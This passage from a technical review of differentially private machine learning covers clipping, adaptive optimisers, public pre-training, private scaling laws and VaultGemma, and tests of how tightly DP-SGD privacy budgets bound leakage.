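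**Clipping limit and learning rate.** De and colleagues divide the clipped gradients by the clipping limit C, so changing C does not change the step length. Once C is below the length of every gradient, all clipped gradients have equal length, and lowering C further has no effect. Because a wide range of small limits works almost equally well, they suggest that reducing noise may matter more than avoiding distortion. Tramèr and Boneh used C = 0.1 throughout and found no benefit from adjusting it during training. These limits shorten most gradients, whereas the limit in Bombari and Mondelli's proof almost never shortens any. The best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size for small batches and stayed constant for large ones.

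Finding good settings takes many runs on the private data, and neither group counts those runs in ε. ScatterNet features need less tuning. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the worst setting that Tramèr and Boneh tried for a linear classifier on these features beat the best setting for a network trained on pixels.

In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same techniques help on two sets of medical images, CheXpert (chest X-rays) and EyePACS (retina photographs). They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. The table shows results for a small convolutional network on ScatterNet features at ε = 3. Later rows omit any technique that did not help.

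| Technique | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Chest X-rays, AUC | Retinas, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 79.2% | 57.1% |
| Best normalisation | 68.3% | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| + batches of 4,096 | 66.5% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| + weight standardisation | 69.0% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| + augmentations | 69.2% | 81.4% | 65.7% |
| + weight averaging | 68.1% | 82.2% | 66.7% |

Normalisation helped on every dataset, but the other techniques had small and inconsistent effects on the medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to such data. But the later techniques also added at most 0.9 points to this model on CIFAR-10, whereas they added 13.4 to the Wide-ResNet. The model's fixed features may therefore explain much of the difference. Mokhtari and colleagues also used at most eight augmentations and trained for only 20 passes through the data.

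### Adaptive optimisers

An adaptive optimiser sets a separate step size for each weight. Adam, the most popular one, divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A simpler method, SignSGD, uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate and moves every weight by the same amount, η. The private versions, DP-Adam and DP-SignSGD, apply these rules to gradients that already contain privacy noise, so they use the same privacy budget as DP-SGD.

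Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, compare DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD as ε shrinks and all other settings stay fixed. The standard deviation of the privacy noise, σ_b, then grows as 1/ε. Under DP-SGD, the loss levels off at a value that includes a term proportional to ησ_b², as in the least-squares formula of Lin and colleagues. For small ε, the privacy penalty therefore grows as 1/ε². The loss approaches this level at a rate that does not depend on ε.

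Under DP-SignSGD, noise cannot make a step longer, but it makes the sign less reliable. If a weight's useful gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the sign is right 54% of the time, and the weight advances by 8% of η per step on average. With twice the noise, it advances by 4%. Training speed is therefore proportional to ε, while the random part of each step stays the same size. The loss levels off at a value proportional to ησ_b, so the penalty grows only as 1/ε.

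Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also derive a value of ε below which DP-SignSGD has the smaller penalty. This threshold is less informative than the two rates. In their formulas, DP-SGD's penalty is proportional to the variance of the total gradient noise per weight, and DP-SignSGD's penalty is proportional to the square root of that variance. The threshold is the ε at which the variance equals 1, so multiplying the loss by a constant would change the variance and move the threshold. The comparison also uses the same η for both methods, although η means something different in each.

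DP-SignSGD's advantage over DP-SGD mostly disappears when the learning rate is tuned for each ε. DP-SGD's best learning rate is proportional to ε, and when DP-SGD uses that rate, both methods have error bounds that grow as 1/ε. DP-SignSGD's best learning rate barely depends on ε, so one search can work for several privacy budgets. Fewer searches help protect privacy because each search on private data reveals a little more about the data.

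The experiments used a simple quadratic function and logistic regression on two text datasets, IMDB and StackOverflow. The final losses followed the predicted rates, and DP-Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD. Even with tuning, DP-SGD initially looked much worse at small ε because the search had not included low enough learning rates. It matched the adaptive methods after Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues extended the search. These problems are all convex, so the experiments are weak evidence about deep image networks.

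### Fine-tuning networks trained on public images

Public pre-training removes most of the accuracy loss on standard benchmarks. De and colleagues trained networks without privacy on public images, then continued training them with DP-SGD on the private images. JFT-4B is an internal dataset of four billion labelled images. The value of δ is 10⁻⁵ for the CIFAR datasets and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for ImageNet.

| Private data | Pre-training data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
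|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 70.3% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

The same ImageNet model reached 88.5% accuracy without privacy and 77.6% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, pre-training raised accuracy from 56.4% to 94.7%. Better pre-trained networks always gave better private networks, even when they were larger, so the better features helped more than the extra privacy noise from more weights hurt.

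*Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, a 2025 paper, uses a different method, which generates artificial images with differential privacy and trains an ordinary classifier on them. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy fell little as ε decreased, even though many of the images became unrecognisable. The classifier was pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain part of this stability.

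CIFAR-10 is a favourable case because ImageNet contains similar pictures. On the retina photographs, Mokhtari and colleagues obtained the following AUC values at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet features, small network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, last layer only | 67.7% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, all layers | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

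On the retinal images, raising ε from 1 to 8 adds 1.4 points when training only the last layer and 11.5 when training all layers. ImageNet features are evidently not good enough for these images, and learning better ones from the private data requires a larger ε. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, pre-training helps most at small ε, because the public features already suffice. On the chest X-rays at ε = 1, a network pre-trained on ImageNet reached an AUC of 78.5%, only slightly above the 78.2% of a network using ScatterNet features.

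Xu and Chen varied the difference between public and private images by rotating the private ones. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and fine-tuned it on rotated test images at ε = 3. Its accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5°, 43% at 45° and 37% at 67.5°. This decline agrees with their theory. The theory also predicts that pre-training does harm at large angles, but showing that would require comparing these accuracies with those of a model trained from scratch on the same rotated images.

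### Whether public data are public

The privacy guarantee in these fine-tuning results covers only the private dataset, not the people whose photographs are in the pre-training data. De and colleagues acknowledge that the pre-training data may also be sensitive. Publicly available photographs may show people who never agreed to this use.

The two datasets can also overlap. De and colleagues meant to remove all copies of ImageNet images from their pre-training data, but at first removed only copies of the images used for testing. Copies of the supposedly private training images could therefore have remained in the pre-training data, where no choice of ε would protect them because pre-training was not private. After they corrected the mistake and repeated the experiments, several results improved, which they attribute to the removal of low-quality images.

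Mokhtari and colleagues discuss a related criticism by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, who question whether the usual benchmarks measure progress on sensitive data. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain photos of everyday objects, whereas a hospital's images may be unlike anything on the internet.

The reply in favour of pre-training is that its guarantee still has value. If the public data are free of privacy constraints and contain no copies of private records, the stated ε holds for everyone in the private dataset. Pre-training can also improve accuracy enough to make a much smaller ε practical. This answers the objection only for carefully chosen public data, not for images collected from the internet without checks.

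ScatterNets avoid this problem because they need no pre-training images. Mokhtari and colleagues also describe a method by Tang and colleagues that learns its starting features from randomly generated images. On CIFAR-10, the method outperformed both ScatterNets and Wide-ResNets trained from scratch. Mokhtari and colleagues propose reporting results without public data separately from results for each standard pre-training dataset. They also propose reporting zero-shot accuracy, which a public model achieves without seeing any private examples, because training on private data has not helped if it doesn't beat that accuracy. One large public model had a zero-shot AUC of 59% on the chest X-rays and 51% on the retinal images, which is close to guessing.

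### Accuracy on common and rare images

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that private training reduces accuracy more for minority classes than for majority ones, which agrees with the theory for unequal groups.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar gap within classes, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They scored each test image by how much it adds to the variation within its class, and treated images with high scores as long-tailed. Ordinary training was about equally accurate on images with high and low scores, but private training was markedly less accurate on those with high scores.

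This is good evidence that private training does worse on atypical images, but weaker evidence that suppressed memorisation is the cause. The score measures how unusual an image's pixels are, not whether the network needs a memorised example to recognise it. A network that has learned only the most obvious features of each class would show the same gap, and the low training accuracies that De and colleagues measured make this explanation plausible. Xu and Chen likewise found that many of the MNIST digits a private network got wrong at ε = 3 were badly written.

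Pre-training on public data may narrow these gaps. Xu and Chen cite a 2023 study by Berrada and colleagues in which networks pre-trained this way lost less accuracy and had milder side effects of this kind. A group that is also rare in the public data may benefit less. In ImageNet, for example, more than 45% of images come from the United States and only 3% from China and India combined, according to Xu and Chen.

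### Whether better features act like a stronger signal

According to the theory, a higher signal-to-noise ratio makes up for a smaller ε or fewer examples. Two groups tried to change this ratio in real images. Ding and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-20 with differential privacy. Accuracy fell as they added more noise, especially at small ε. Xu and Chen shrank the object in each image by adding a border and resizing the result. At ε = 3, going from no border to the widest one lowered accuracy from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 97% to 86% on MNIST.

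Both results agree with the theory, but both changes also make the task harder for ordinary training. Shrinking an object removes detail. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the network was trained on noisy images and tested on clean ones, so the training and test data also differed in quality. The relevant test is whether the gap between private and ordinary training widens as image quality falls.

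Handcrafted features are a more indirect test. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained on pixels needs about ten times as many private examples to beat ScatterNet features. Under the repaired condition from Ding and colleagues' proof, nε·SNR^q ≥ 1, with q = 3, ten times as many examples make up for an SNR that is lower by a factor of 2.2. If CIFAR-10 followed that model, ScatterNet features would help about as much as doubling the SNR.

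Tramèr and Boneh attribute the advantage of handcrafted features to faster training. At low learning rates, private and ordinary training progress at nearly the same pace, and handcrafted features speed up both. In the theory, a stronger signal has the same effect. Rescaling the features can also speed up training, even though it adds no information about the label. After 20 passes of ordinary training, a linear classifier on ScatterNet features reached 58.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without normalisation and 70.7% with it.

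But changes to the network can also speed up training. Group normalisation raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy by more than 15 points on the same images. The SNR is a property of the data, so it cannot explain that gain. High private accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of a strong signal.

Nobody can determine from a benchmark how large the effect of the SNR is. Ding and colleagues know how much noise they added, but not how much the images already contained or how long the signal vector is. Without those two quantities, nobody can calculate n·SNR^q for CIFAR-10, or tell whether a network trained at ε = 1 fails because the signal is too weak or because its settings make it learn too slowly.

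## Scaling laws and a privately trained language model

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amounts of training text and computation. Researchers fit such laws to many small training runs and use them to plan a large one. The method does not require knowing the signal-to-noise ratio, which nobody can measure for text or photographs. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, fitted a scaling law for private training. Google then used a refined version to plan VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters (trained weights).

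### The noise-batch ratio

McKenna and colleagues measure privacy noise by the noise-batch ratio, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size B. With a clipping limit of 1, the ratio equals the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient. A multiplier of 3 with batches of a million examples gives a ratio of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

They assume that, for a given model and number of steps, the privacy budget ε, the batch size B and the number of training examples n affect the loss only through this ratio, because privacy noise usually far exceeds the random variation from sampling a batch. This assumption saves a great deal of computation. They could train every model with batches of only 1,024, add a chosen amount of noise, and calculate afterwards which combinations of ε, n and B would have required that amount. Varying ε directly would have required new runs for every dataset size and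 batch size.

They used a private version of Adam to train BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. These models learn to fill in missing words. The grid had 18 noise-batch ratios between 2⁻²³ and 2⁻⁶, plus runs without noise, and three learning rates. Each run lasted up to 128,000 steps, and they recorded the loss every 100 steps.

The law is essentially a large table. McKenna and colleagues smoothed the measurements so that the loss always falls with more steps and rises with more noise. They extended each curve beyond 128,000 steps with the formula E + A/T^α and interpolated between the measured points on logarithmic scales. To plan a run, one lists every combination of model size, batch size and number of steps that a given amount of computation allows. Privacy accounting software gives the noise-batch ratio for each combination, and the table gives the predicted loss.

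They also fitted a formula for the loss,

E + A/p^0.47 + K/D^0.12 + H·s^0.95·p^0.07,

where p is the number of parameters, D the number of examples processed, s an S-shaped function of the noise-batch ratio, and E, A, K and H are constants. In the last term, which is the penalty for noise, ten times as many parameters raise the penalty by only 17%. Under the classical √p rate it would more than triple. The choice of s has no theoretical basis, and McKenna and colleagues prefer the table for their main results, but the small exponent is further evidence against a large general penalty for model size.

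### The best configuration for one budget

Suppose that 100 million people each contribute one sequence of 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The privacy budget is ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, and the computation budget is 4.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. McKenna and colleagues find that the best configuration for this case has 330 million parameters and uses 49,000 steps with batches of 880,000 sequences. The table compares this configuration with the common non-private rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

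| | Private training, ε = 4 | Non-private rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 330 million | 19 billion |
| Tokens processed | 22 trillion | 380 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 67,000 | 20 |
| Passes through the data | 430 | 7.5 |

For the same computation, the private model is 58 times smaller and processes 58 times as many tokens. Most of the computation goes into large batches, which reduce the noise-batch ratio, but only up to a batch size of roughly n√(ε/T). McKenna and colleagues take this rule from earlier work, and here it gives about 900,000, almost exactly the batch size they found. Many other configurations come within 1% of the lowest loss.

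The prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used batches of 1,024 and less than one pass through the data. They therefore could not measure the effect of repeating each sequence 430 times. McKenna and colleagues note that the law fits better when each person keeps supplying new text.

### Why more computation or a larger ε soon stops helping

Extra computation can go toward larger batches, more steps or a larger model. Larger batches stop reducing the noise at a batch size of about n√(ε/T). More steps require more noise in each step at the same ε, and a larger model does not reduce the noise. Raising ε helps little when batches are small, because each step still needs enough noise to hide an example in its batch.

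The next table gives the lowest loss for each combination of n and ε, with as much computation as is useful.

| Training sequences n | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

With ten times as many training sequences, ε can fall from 64 to 4 at almost the same loss. The formula in the first section explains why. Lowering ε this far requires about 11 times as much noise, but ten times as much data reduces the noise on the averaged gradient tenfold. Because the fitted law depends on ε and n only through the noise-batch ratio, this match is not independent evidence.

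The amount of computation that is useful is less certain. For 100 million sequences at ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues put the limit at about 10²⁰ operations in one place and 5.2 × 10²¹ in another. They also warn that runs with the same ε and δ can differ in how well they resist attacks. At ε = 8, changing only the batch size barely changed the predicted loss but considerably changed how well an attacker could tell who was in the data.

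### VaultGemma's training and privacy budget

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained entirely with DP-SGD on the text used for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. According to Google's model card, VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model trained this way when it was released.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| ε | at most 2.0 |
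| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protected unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Average batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |

The 13 trillion tokens of training text make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence entered about four batches. The model processed 53,000 tokens per parameter. Under the non-private rule, the same amount of computation would train a model with about 50 billion parameters. The final loss was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction.

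By the tiers in the first section, ε = 2 is a reasonable guarantee and close to a strong one. The value of δ is less strict, because it is slightly above 1/n (0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰) and the standard advice is to set it well below 1/n.

The noise-batch ratio is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which over a billion parameters gives a noise vector about 4% as long as the clipping limit. Random variation from sampling the batch is at most about 0.14% of the limit, so privacy noise dominates, as McKenna and colleagues assume.

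VaultGemma's batches were about a hundred times smaller than n√(ε/T), which is 57 million, so the available computation limited its accuracy more than ε did. The table gives rough estimates of how much the noise-batch ratio would fall if one quantity doubled and the number of steps stayed the same. The method used for VaultGemma reproduces the published noise multiplier to within a few per cent.

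| Change | Example with 100 million sequences | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 2% | 47% |
| Double ε | 45% | 14% |
| Double the number of sequences | 47% | 6% |

A looser budget of ε = 4 would have reduced VaultGemma's noise by only about 14%, so the strict budget cost it little.

### Benchmark scores and the test for memorised text

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with the largest GPT-2, from 2019, and with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of similar size. All scores are percentages, and the "Guessing" column gives the expected score for random answers.

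| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a text's continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
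| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on every benchmark, by 3 to 29 points. Sinha and colleagues describe it as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, because GPT-2 was six years old and clearly outscores VaultGemma on two of the six benchmarks they share. The gap to Gemma 3 does not measure the effect of privacy alone, since the two models also differ in training text and design.

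Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorised text by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed 10% of the text to differ, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some samples. With no matches in a million samples, the true rate is very likely below about three in a million. Other prompts or more determined attacks might still extract training text.

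### What protecting a sequence does not cover

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. If a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model responds much as if it had never trained on that sequence. For example, if the model would otherwise produce a certain phone number with a probability of one in ten billion, training on one sequence containing the number can raise that probability to at most 8.5 in ten billion.

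The privacy guarantee doesn't prevent the model from learning a fact that appears in many sequences. This lets the model learn common knowledge, but a private fact can also appear many times. Someone's address may be on several websites, and a long document about one person fills several sequences. VaultGemma's training data also include some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

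Applying the privacy inequality once per copy raises ε from 2 to 14 for seven sequences, and δ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 14, the probability of an output can change by a factor of 1.2 million, so the guarantee gives very little protection. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom. That requires more noise or more users.

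### Private pre-training in 2026

Studies from 2026 show that private pre-training is much harder with less data. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 586,000 sequences at ε = 8. The lowest private loss was 6.33, compared with 4.10 for a non-private run with the same batch size of 1,024. The private model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 1 in 560, and the non-private model gave it 1 in 60.

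The best batch size rose from 32–64 sequences without privacy to 1,024–4,096 with it. Without privacy, Muon, an optimiser that equalises the strength of an update across directions in each weight matrix, was best at every batch size. With privacy, Adam had the lowest loss overall, but the four optimisers' best losses differed by at most 0.25, so better optimisers alone have not closed the gap between private and non-private training.

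Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, explain why settings tuned on a small private model can fail on a wider one. In a wide layer, privacy noise spreads over all directions of the weight matrix, while the gradient is concentrated in a few. If the learning rate is chosen to keep the total update the right size, the useful part of the update shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. They therefore give the small model proportionally more noise. With this method, they transferred a learning rate from a 76-million-parameter model to a 788-million-parameter one, both trained on Shakespeare's text. They expect the problem to disappear with batches as large as VaultGemma's, where noise is small relative to the gradient.

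In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured factual accuracy by asking models to write encyclopedia articles and using another language model to check each claim. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
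| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random topics | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is the fairest comparison for VaultGemma because it was trained on the same mixture of text, although it has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma scores 6 to 11 points lower. On science articles, it does no better than GPT-2, even though the articles did not exist when GPT-2 was trained.

### Private fine-tuning of language models

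As with images, private fine-tuning usually loses less accuracy than private pre-training, but the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Google now promotes private fine-tuning. In the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that fine-tune models on their own data.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science topics that were not in its original training data. On AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Without fine-tuning on the new articles, 32.9% were correct, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned none of the new facts. On science topics, private fine-tuning scored only about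 2.5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared at different frequencies. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. But the facts made up only 580 sentences per pass, and the noise on the averaged gradient would be far lower with a large dataset. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how often a fact must appear in training for VaultGemma to learn it.

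*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) found larger losses. They fine-tuned four models on about 83,000 examples, including email addresses and phone numbers that appeared up to 50 times. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing gives about 33%.

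| Model | Ordinary | Clipping only | Private, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

These figures overstate the necessary loss because Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and a batch size of 64 in every run. Batches this small work well for ordinary training but waste much of a privacy budget.

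The privately fine-tuned models revealed none of the secrets. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 revealed 88% of the secrets that appeared ten times, and VaultGemma revealed 46% of those that appeared 50 times. Private pre-training evidently does not protect data added later. Private fine-tuning protected the secrets better than it guarantees, since a secret repeated 50 times at ε = 5 has a combined ε of 250. But a model that has barely learned its task may also have had little chance to learn the secrets.

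Larger models and more trainable weights do not reliably improve private fine-tuning. *SynBench* (2025) compared privately fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on generating artificial text. The smallest model produced the most useful text on one dataset at every ε up to 4. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) compared training all weights with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. On newspaper text at ε = 5, training all weights gave a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 48, and LoRA gave about 54. A variant of LoRA with only 65,600 trainable weights reached 48.7, slightly worse than training all weights.

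### What causes the loss of accuracy

These results show that private pre-training at ε = 2 can reach an accuracy close to that of a non-private model from 2019 if it uses billions of sequences and very large batches. With hundreds of thousands of sequences, even ε = 8 leaves a large gap between private and non-private accuracy.

Noise seems to cause more of this gap than clipping. In Noor and colleagues' runs, clipping alone left MNLI accuracy unchanged or improved it, while adding noise lowered it by 13 to 33 points. McKenna and colleagues likewise found that with clipping but no noise, the best model size and amount of training text grow together roughly as they do in ordinary training.

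It is less clear how the noise lowers accuracy. VaultGemma's largest gap to Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts. This fits Feldman's argument that learning rare examples requires memorisation, which privacy limits. But GPT-2, which was trained without privacy noise, does even worse on TriviaQA, so VaultGemma's low score may only reflect a weaker model. A better test would be to train a non-private model on the same text, stop training when its loss matches VaultGemma's, and compare the two on rare and common facts. If privacy specifically suppresses memorisation, VaultGemma should do worse on the rare ones.

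The scaling law also cannot show whether privacy noise ever helps, as Shi and colleagues proved it can in their small network. McKenna and colleagues assumed that more noise always raises the loss and adjusted their measurements to fit that assumption, which would hide a small benefit.

One result from the scaling-law experiments remains unexplained. At the same noise-batch ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the smallest model reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192, even though smaller batches add more random variation. The researchers ruled out the learning rate and better generalisation as causes, and saw the same pattern with separate training software. In the larger model they tested, the pattern appeared only at the highest noise level. The noise-batch ratio therefore does not fully capture how noise affects learning, although it predicted VaultGemma's loss to within 1%.

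## How tight the reported privacy budget is

The budget calculated in the first section assumes an attacker who sees every noisy step, but most organisations release only the final model. If that model leaks less than the budget indicates, they could train with less noise or for more steps at the same true level of privacy.

### A minimum noise level for one pass through the data

For an attacker who does see every step, Ertan and van Dijk prove a limit from below. They consider one epoch, a single pass through the training data, in which the program shuffles the examples and divides them into M batches. The noise multiplier must then be at least

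1/√(2 ln M),

or training leaks at least a stated amount. The threshold is 0.27 for M = 1,000 and falls very slowly as M grows. At 23 million batches it is still 0.17.

They measure leakage with a trade-off curve. Suppose the attacker has to guess whether Anna's record was in the training data. A false positive is a wrong guess that it was, and a false negative is a wrong guess that it was not. For each false positive rate, the curve gives the lowest false negative rate that any attacker can achieve. If training reveals nothing, the best the attacker can do is guess at random, and the two rates add up to 1. The curve is then a straight line, and leakage pulls it below that line. The separation is the greatest distance between the curve and the line. Below the noise threshold, it is at least

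(1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

For M = 1,000 this is 0.32, which means that some attacker gets the sum of the two error rates down to 0.55.

The proof uses the subtraction attack from the first section. Without Anna's record, the attacker has M independent draws from a standard Gaussian, one per batch. With it, one draw at an unknown position is shifted up by 1 divided by the noise multiplier, so less noise makes the record easier to detect. At the threshold, the shift is √(2 ln M), or 3.7 for M = 1,000, and the attacker guesses that the record is present whenever the largest draw exceeds 3.7. If the record is absent, this happens only about 10% of the time. If it is present, the shifted draw exceeds 3.7 half of the time, and occasionally another draw does so instead, which leaves a false negative rate of about 45%.

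The result also holds when each example enters each batch independently with probability 1/M. An example then has about a 37% chance of entering no batch during the epoch, in which case the attacker learns nothing about it. Otherwise, the attacker does at least as well as under shuffling. The threshold stays the same, and the guaranteed separation falls by 37%, to 0.20 for M = 1,000.

This theorem does not rule out strong privacy, because a separation of 0.32 implies only that ε is at least 0.96, and an ε of 1 counts as strong. In practice, though, noise at the threshold is far too weak to give strong privacy. Using accounting software by Chua and colleagues, Ertan and van Dijk calculated that for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 (M = 390, threshold 0.29), ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25. Runs with a useful budget use noise well above the threshold. VaultGemma's noise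 multiplier was 0.614, and the best CIFAR-10 runs of De and colleagues at ε = 8 used a multiplier of about 3.

Ertan and van Dijk also measured the accuracy lost at the threshold. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 25 epochs with shuffled batches. The third column gives the noise-batch ratio from the previous section.

| Batch size | Noise multiplier | Noise-batch ratio | Ordinary training | With clipping and noise |
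|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.0006 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

On AG News, a collection of news articles, a transformer with 136 million parameters fell from 91.4% to 82.6% with batches of 128.

These accuracy losses are larger than they need to be. Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning rate for ordinary training and kept it for private training. With large batches, longer training and settings tuned for privacy, De and colleagues reached about 80% on CIFAR-10 at a noise multiplier ten times as high. Ertan and van Dijk's experiments therefore show only how much accuracy is lost when noise is added to an ordinary training setup.

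### Shuffled training with a budget for random sampling

Most implementations report the privacy budget for independent sampling. Chua and colleagues showed that shuffling gives a weaker guarantee, and Ertan and van Dijk build on that work.

Shuffling can hide a record less well than it appears to, as an extreme dataset shows. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and every example except Anna's has a gradient of length 1 in the direction opposite to hers. A shuffled batch of 128 without Anna's record then adds up to −128 in her direction. The batch with her record adds up to −126, or to −127 if a blank record has replaced hers, so it differs from the other batches by 2 or by 1. The missing opposite gradient helps to reveal which batch to examine. Under independent sampling, the other examples enter a batch regardless of whether hers does, so they give no such clue.

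Shuffling can give a much larger ε than independent sampling. For one epoch of 390 batches with a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an exact calculation gives an ε below 0.5 under independent sampling. Under shuffling, an attacker who looks for a batch that stands out by more than 5.95 finds one with probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ if Anna's record is present and 0.09 × 10⁻⁵ if it is blank. Subtracting δ from the larger probability and dividing by the smaller gives about 33, so ε is at least ln 33 ≈ 3.5. A trainer who shuffled but reported the budget for independent sampling would therefore understate ε by a factor of at least seven.

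Each example takes part in only one step of a shuffled epoch, so the budget for a single full-batch step with the same multiplier is always valid for the epoch. Here that budget is an ε of 4.4. At the threshold, where the noise is much weaker, the lower and upper limits that Ertan and van Dijk report for shuffling with batches of 128 agree to within 0.01, so shuffling adds practically no privacy there.

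Newer sampling methods avoid the mismatch by randomly assigning each example to one or more steps. They are nearly as convenient as shuffling, and their budgets are close to those for independent sampling. The noise threshold also applies to them when each example is used in exactly one step per epoch.

### Releasing only the final model

An attacker who sees only the final weights has less information, because noise from later steps can hide an example's effect on earlier ones. Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that, for smooth convex losses, the privacy loss eventually stops growing with the number of steps. Their result requires gradients of limited length and weights confined to a bounded set, so the program moves the weights back into the set whenever a step takes them outside it.

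The argument compares two runs that use the same noise but differ in one example. If the learning rate is not too high, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two sets of weights further apart, so an early difference between the runs cannot grow by itself. The difference also cannot exceed R, the diameter of the bounded set.

Now look at the last k steps. In the notation of the first section, the differing example adds about kΔ²/(2σ_b²) to ρ during these steps. Everything that happened before them amounts to a distance of at most R. The noise of k steps can hide this distance in k equal parts, which costs about R²/(2kη²σ_b²). The sum of the two costs is lowest at

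k = R/(ηΔ),

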